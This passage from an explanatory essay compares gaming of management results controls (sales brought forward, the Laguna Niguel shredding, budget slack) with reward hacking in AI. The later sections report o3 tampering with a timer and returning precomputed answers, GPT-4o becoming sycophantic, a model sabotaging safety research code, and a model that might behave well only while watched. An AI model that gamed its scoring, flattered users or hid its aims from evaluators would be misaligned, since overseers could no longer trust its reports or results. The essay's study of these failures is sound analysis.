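| Bring forward 5 at a cost of 1 | 101 | 95 | 196 |

Both methods turn a missed target into a success. The accounting method only moves profit from one year to another, although it misleads anyone who relies on the report. The operating method makes the company poorer by 1, yet it is harder to challenge because the customers, sales and money are all real.

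It also leaves the manager with a bigger gap to close. If next year's target is again 100, the unit starts 5 short instead of 3. The discount costs a fifth of the profit moved, so closing a gap of 5 means bringing forward 5/0.8 = 6.25. The year after, the gap is 6.25 and the manager must bring forward 7.8. The amount grows by a quarter each year. After five years, the discounts have cost the company about 8 in total, while the unit has reported meeting every target.

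An outsider can't identify such behavior from the transaction alone. The same discount would be good business if the customers might otherwise have bought from a competitor. Van der Stede similarly argues that some cuts to research spending are myopic, but that dropping a hopeless project helps in both the short and the long run.

### Evidence from companies

Merchant (1990), in *The effects of financial controls on data manipulation and management Myopia*, studied whether financial controls lead to manipulation and short-term thinking. He measured short-term thinking by the share of time managers spent on matters that would affect profit within given periods, and by how far financial controls limited their discretionary spending. He took such limits as a sign that the controls discouraged new ideas.

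A later review by Marginson, in *Accounting Controls Cause Short-Termism*, reports that the two measures gave different results. Managers who felt more affected by financial controls reported more discouragement of new ideas, but the link between controls and a less long-term outlook was, in Merchant's words, "barely statistically significant". Even the clearer result is a correlation, which cannot show that the controls caused the discouragement.

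Chow, Kato and Merchant (1993; final version 1996) extended this research to Japan in *The Use of Organizational Controls and Their Effects on Data Manipulation*. They compared Toshiba with an American manufacturer of similar size in the same industry. The study covered five controls on managers of profit centers, the units a company holds responsible for their own profit: income targets, expense targets, limits on staff numbers, required approvals, and directives from superiors.

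*The use of organizational controls and their effects on data manipulation* (Doan, 2003) summarizes the predictions and results. The researchers based their predictions on survey scores for national culture, which rated Japan 46 for individualism and the United States 91. The data did not support their prediction that the more individualistic Americans would face tighter controls overall. As predicted, Toshiba's managers faced tighter approval procedures and tighter control through directives, and they manipulated measures and discouraged new ideas less than American managers under equally tight controls.

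The study covered one company per country, so it can't separate national culture from other differences between the two firms. The researchers also collected the American and Japanese data several years apart. Toshiba's later history is another reason for caution, because whatever restrained its managers at the time of the study did not protect the company permanently. In 2015 its chief executive, Hisao Tanaka, resigned after an inquiry found that the company had inflated its profits. Van der Stede cites a *Financial Times* report that three generations of chief executives had pressed employees to meet aggressive short-term targets, and that the pressure grew as earnings fell.

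In a third study, *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls*, Van der Stede (2000) examined whether suppressing one form of gaming encourages another. He surveyed 153 general managers of business units about their budgets, slack and time horizons. Units with rigid budgetary controls had less slack, and managers with less slack focused more on short-term results. He later compared this pattern to whack-a-mole. More profitable units had looser controls and more slack, and their managers tended to think further ahead.

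The effect on managers' outlook seems modest. In *The relationship between two consequences of budgetary controls*, a summary of the study, Taylor (2004) reports that the statistical model explained 25.1 percent of the variation in slack but only 6.7 percent of the variation in time orientation. The managers were all in Belgium and rated themselves. Also, a focus on short-term results does not prove that a manager is sacrificing long-term value.

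Gaming is more clearly linked to accounting measures. Soobaroyen (2007), in *Management Control Systems and Managerial Dysfunctional Behaviour*, surveyed 130 managers in Australian manufacturing companies. Managers reported more gaming and manipulation of information when their superiors relied more on accounting measures to judge performance. This was also a survey, so some superiors may have relied on the figures because they already distrusted their managers.

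### Do accounting controls cause myopia?

In 2009 Marginson called the claim that accounting controls make managers short-sighted "more conceptual fiction than empirical fact", though textbooks often treat it as established. He uses "short-termism" for what Merchant and Van der Stede call myopia, and "myopia" for limited foresight, which need not harm a company. The distinction matters because attention to the short term can be right. Van Rinsum points out in *Performance Measurement and Managerial Time Orientation* that a company running out of cash needs a quick improvement in its results.

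Marginson found only one study, Merchant's from 1990, that reported a direct association between financial controls and short-termism. Van der Stede found no direct effect of budgetary control style on managers' time orientation, only an indirect one through slack. In another study, top managers used accounting returns to turn their subordinates' attention toward the long term. Marginson also noted that nobody had tested whether adding non-financial measures, the usual remedy, reduces the short-termism that financial measures supposedly cause.

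One older result fits the textbook view better. Managers whose superiors judged them on both budget and efficiency criteria spent 12 percent of their time on long-term planning, compared with 7.5 percent for other managers. But this could mean that relying on the budget alone is the problem, and that accounting measures do no harm when combined with others.

Marginson concedes that researchers may have missed a real effect because they measured short-termism badly. Asking managers how they divide their time shows what they emphasize, but not whether they give up future profit. The manager in the example could arrange the early sales in an afternoon, which would hardly show up in a survey of working time.

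He also examined only the effect of accounting controls themselves and set aside the bonuses that companies attach to them. In a results control, those rewards are part of the control. The research he reviewed therefore gives little reason to think that measuring profit makes managers short-sighted, but it does not show that a bonus for reaching a profit target is harmless.

### Auditing the figures

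An audit works best against falsification, because the auditor can compare the report with the facts, but the auditor has to check the right facts. At Laguna Niguel, an auditor would have had to choose documents that the file room had supposedly processed and look for them in the files.

Such a check does not have to be large. If a share p of the processed documents is missing, a random sample of n documents will include at least one missing document with a probability of about

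1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When 5 percent of the documents are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing document. When most are missing, a handful is enough. But the auditor needs a record of what arrived to draw the sample from. After the shredding, the prosecutor told Broder that investigators would never know exactly what the workers had destroyed.

The INS responded mainly with action controls. Its own employees took over all shredding and reviewed the material first, and INS monitors stayed in the contractor's workspaces whenever the contractor's staff were there. It also tracked incoming applications more closely to account for each one. Soobaroyen's findings give this approach some support, since the Australian managers reported less gaming where standard operating procedures were stronger. These measures can cause resentment, and Thorén compares control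 to telling people "I don't trust you". They also cost money and take time.

Audits are much less useful against data management. An auditor can confirm that the customers received their discount and the goods, but deciding whether the sale should have waited until next year requires a judgment about the business.

### Loosening the targets

A company can instead reduce the temptation by setting a lower target. If the target is 95, a manager who expects 97 has no need to bring sales forward, and the company keeps the 1 that the discount would have cost. Van der Stede's findings suggest that such slack may also encourage managers to think further ahead. But the company then pays a bonus for a result below what it wanted, and a manager who could have reached 100 has less reason to try.

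The company could also remove the threshold. Suppose the manager receives 1 percent of each year's profit. Bringing forward the sales then raises this year's bonus by 0.04 and lowers next year's by 0.05, so the manager loses money by doing it, unless they expect to leave before next year's bonus. But the company pays something even in a bad year, and it loses the clear goal that a target provides. The manager can also still gain by inventing sales, since false profit earns the same 1 percent as real profit.

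Managers may also consider how a false report affects their colleagues. Maas and van Rinsum (2013), in *How control system design influences performance misreporting*, argue that this depends on how the company structures rewards and what it discloses about individual performance reports. If managers share a fixed bonus pool, for example, one who exaggerates takes money from the others.

### Giving superiors better information

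Slack depends on private information, so head office can reduce it by learning more about the work. It can compare similar units, study past results or send its own analysts. This takes senior managers' time and requires knowledge that results controls were supposed to make unnecessary. If head office uses the information to remove all the slack, it may also cause the short-term behavior that Van der Stede found.

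Involving managers in setting budgets is another way to learn what they know. Soobaroyen found less gaming and less manipulation of information where managers participated more, even though participation could give them a chance to bargain for easy targets.

Many companies rely on business unit controllers, accountants who work alongside a unit's managers and report on its finances, but who can come under pressure to help the unit. *Why Business Unit Controllers Create Budget Slack* (2010) reports an experiment on how 136 management accountants responded to social pressure to create slack. Their response depended on the combination of how involved they were in the unit's decisions and how Machiavellian they were, or willing to manipulate others for their own ends. A controller who helps run the unit may learn more about it, but head office can't assume the controller will report everything.

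Superiors also have to act on what they learn. At Laguna Niguel, the production reports showed abnormally high numbers during the shredding, and the deputy site manager saw them. Salazar admitted that she could have stopped the shredding.

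## Applying the same checks to AI systems

AI developers also control by results. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a task, scores what it produces, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The developer does not prescribe the method and often could not. The score is a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for an aim that is hard to measure. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted.

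### Who came first

Merchant's account came before these arguments about AI, and the general idea is older still. V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956) describes an employment agency that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they held as many as they could and spent too little time finding people jobs. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) gives the example of universities that hope for good teaching but reward research.

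Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made the remark about British monetary policy that became Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes his remark that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. For example, the money supply and spending may rise and fall together for years, then stop doing so when a central bank starts to steer the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

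Merchant's 1982 article came after all three works of the 1950s and 1970s, so he could have anticipated only the later work on AI. A brief search found no AI paper that cites him. One may exist, but without evidence of influence it is safer to treat the two lines of work as parallel. AI researchers have borrowed more visibly from economics. For instance, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the theory of contracts that cannot cover every situation.

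### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them. The last column below is an interpretation and comes from neither literature.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Closest match in Merchant and Van der Stede |
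|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy differs from the goal, so a high score is partly error | None |
| Extremal | At extreme scores, the proxy and the goal no longer move together | Displacement under a demanding target |
| Causal | Raising the proxy does not raise the goal, although the two are correlated | Displacement and some gamesmanship |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims games the proxy | Gamesmanship |

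*Embedded Agency* illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Some of the tallest will play badly, although nobody has changed their behavior to suit the measure. Merchant and Van der Stede's side effects all involve people responding to a control, so none of them fits this case. The remedy, also different, is for the team to expect less of its tallest recruits than their height suggests.

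The sales quota discussed earlier resembles the extremal variant, because a quota of five did no harm but a quota of ten cut profit by more than half.

The causal variant covers both displacement and gamesmanship, which Merchant and Van der Stede separate. Patenting a minor invention is displacement, because innovative laboratories tend to file many patents but filing one on a minor invention does not make a laboratory more innovative. The shredding at Laguna Niguel was gamesmanship, because it reduced the backlog of papers without anyone filing them. Manheim and Garrabrant's variants explain why the proxy and the goal diverged, whereas Merchant and Van der Stede ask whether the action brought any real benefit. Their distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy, since a better measure may prevent the minor patents but only an inspection will reveal the shredding.

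The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law is close to gamesmanship but doesn't cover slack. A manager who negotiates an easy target creates slack without manipulating the measure, and none of the four variants includes a target that the person being controlled helps to set.

### Measuring optimization pressure

Merchant and Van der Stede warn that rewarding a poor measure does harm, but they give no way to calculate when the harm begins. AI researchers can calculate this by varying how strongly they optimize a system for a proxy measure and repeating the experiment thousands of times.

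Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers train these models on people's preferences to predict how much people will like an answer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of the true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and used these as proxies.

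The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure. To express this pressure on a common scale, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers differ statistically from the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

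They defined d as the square root of this quantity and found that the gain in true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Early on, the gain grows at a rate of about α. The term in β grows with the square of d and eventually outweighs it. Setting the derivative, α − 2βd, to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has disappeared. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, because the best of a larger sample scores at least as high on average.

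With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers sampled (n) | Pressure (d) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement and have no reason to stop at 147. Proxy models that were larger or trained on more data allowed more optimization before the true reward fell.

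The formula has the same shape as the surplus in Budde's distortion model, which peaked at one bonus rate and fell to zero at twice that rate. The surplus falls in Budde's model because a higher bonus produces extra value that is less than the cost of the extra effort, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiments the answers themselves get worse.

The curve describes models from 2022. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture the adversarial variant, because those models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the scaling laws might break down once models could do this.

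### When more optimization does harm

Later work has asked why some proxies survive heavy optimization and others do not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a very simple model:

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable. The expected value of G is then M/2, so half of any increase in the measured score is real. Selecting higher scores brings smaller gains than it appears to, but it never backfires.

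The result changes when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal. The highest scores then come mainly from huge errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M in this case, so choosing an even higher score lowers the expected value of G.

This may help explain why falsification is so damaging to a results control, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not discuss it. Luck moves a salesperson's figures by a limited amount, but someone who invents sales can report any number. A company that promotes whoever reports the highest sales may therefore do well when everyone is honest, but very badly once a few people falsify their figures.

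In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extend earlier scaling laws to include the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, since more data makes the proxy more accurate. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation and held for both best-of-n and another optimization method. A developer could use such a law to decide whether to buy more data or stop optimizing sooner.

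*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Even when extreme scores are common, drawing more samples can keep helping if most of the highest-scoring answers are correct. Frequent extreme scores are therefore a warning sign only when errors produce them.

### Two cases of reward hacking

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, documented a clear case of manipulation in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a faster program. Instead, o3 found and returned the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the work to finish. In Merchant and Van der Stede's terms, this is falsification, because the recorded time was false and o3 had not written a faster program.

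METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 o3 runs (30 percent) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7 percent) on a broader set of software tasks. It attributed the difference partly to o3 usually being able to see the whole scoring code in the research tasks. Developers can hide this code from a model, but employers have less freedom to hide a bonus formula because employees need to know what they are aiming for.

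An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, is a case of displacement. It made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. The ratings were genuine, and users did like the answers, but the ratings measured immediate approval and not whether the advice was good for users.

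OpenAI's own checks did not prevent the release. Its standard evaluations and a small user trial had good results, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. The company gave more weight to the figures, much as managers do under what Franco-Santos and Otley call the illusion of control.

### A limit on the companies themselves

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a results control on AI developers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that they should share a measure called perplexity and use it to set common safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next pieces of text probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

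log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N).

A lower number means better prediction. Researchers also call this measure pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins.

Under the proposal, companies would promise not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyze the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

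The proposal is still far from a complete results control. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea on November 30, but according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

**Does the measure match the aim?** Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the data and offered to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks in perplexity as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses whatever a model learns through reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used, which compare OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

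| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 is more capable. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a higher loss doesn't reliably rule that out.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if the limit pushed companies to improve their models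 in other ways.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out later training and proposed combining it with other measurements. He and Kaplan therefore disagree more about how much a limit should depend on perplexity than about whether it is complete.

**Can the number move without the result?** A sales target rewards a high figure, so people game it by exaggerating. A perplexity limit stops companies whose models predict too well, which gives them a reason to make a model look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z.

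Another version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model predicts 99 percent of the pieces of text in a test as well as before, but gives each of the rest a probability of one in a million. Those pieces alone would add 0.01 × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.14, to its log-perplexity. If OpenAI's scores use the same units, that would hide most of a year's progress at the 2026 rate. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan also argued that companies could worsen the figure at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

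Such a company would report its score accurately, so recalculating it would reveal nothing. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any hidden abilities. But they admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into pieces or to train a model to predict several pieces at once, just as a manager might have good reasons to offer customers a discount. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and the companies to amend the standard over time.

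**What would the limit encourage?** Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring them) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A safety limit could therefore increase the kind of training in which reward hacking occurs.

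Companies could also keep inventing better pretraining methods and save them until the limit loosened. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and warn that progress could then be very fast. As with slack, a company holds back something it could use, but here the rule requires it to.

Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because it would provide more time and could lead to broader rules. Their most serious concern is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If they are, the limit would not prevent the development it is meant to slow.

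Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies, according to Faisal. These measures cover more of the aim, but a company could still make a model underperform on a capability test. Both Pachocki and Kaplan work for companies that the limit would bind, so they are like managers who help set their own targets.

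### What does not carry over

Merchant and Van der Stede's account applies to AI companies with little change, because these companies employ people, compete for customers and can resent a rule they consider unfair. It applies less well to the companies' AI models.

The clearest difference between employees and AI models is resentment. Unlike the call-center staff whose targets the American retailer raised, a model has no job to leave, and nothing in the cases above suggests that o3 or GPT-4o objected to how it was scored.

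Controls on people can also affect behavior that they do not cover. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) cites experimental evidence that formal controls do this by changing how much people trust one another and return favors. Something similar can happen in a model without any loss of trust. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. After it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the other misbehavior, even though the model still cheated.

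Employment incentives do not carry over to AI systems either. A bonus influences employees because they expect to receive it and can use the money, whereas a training reward changes the model directly by making whatever scored well more likely. A model can therefore learn to hack a test without wanting anything, and some remedies for gaming have no obvious equivalent. For example, a bank can hold back part of a bonus until its loans mature, but this works only on someone who cares about being paid later. Closer inspection and better measures can still be used because they do not depend on what the model wants.

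Self-interest is harder to rule out. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. So o3 could recognize the behavior as unwanted, but its answers do not show whether it had an aim of its own or was repeating what training had rewarded. The difference matters for testing, because a model that has only learned a bad habit will probably show it during an evaluation, while one with its own aims might behave well until it could pursue them without being caught.
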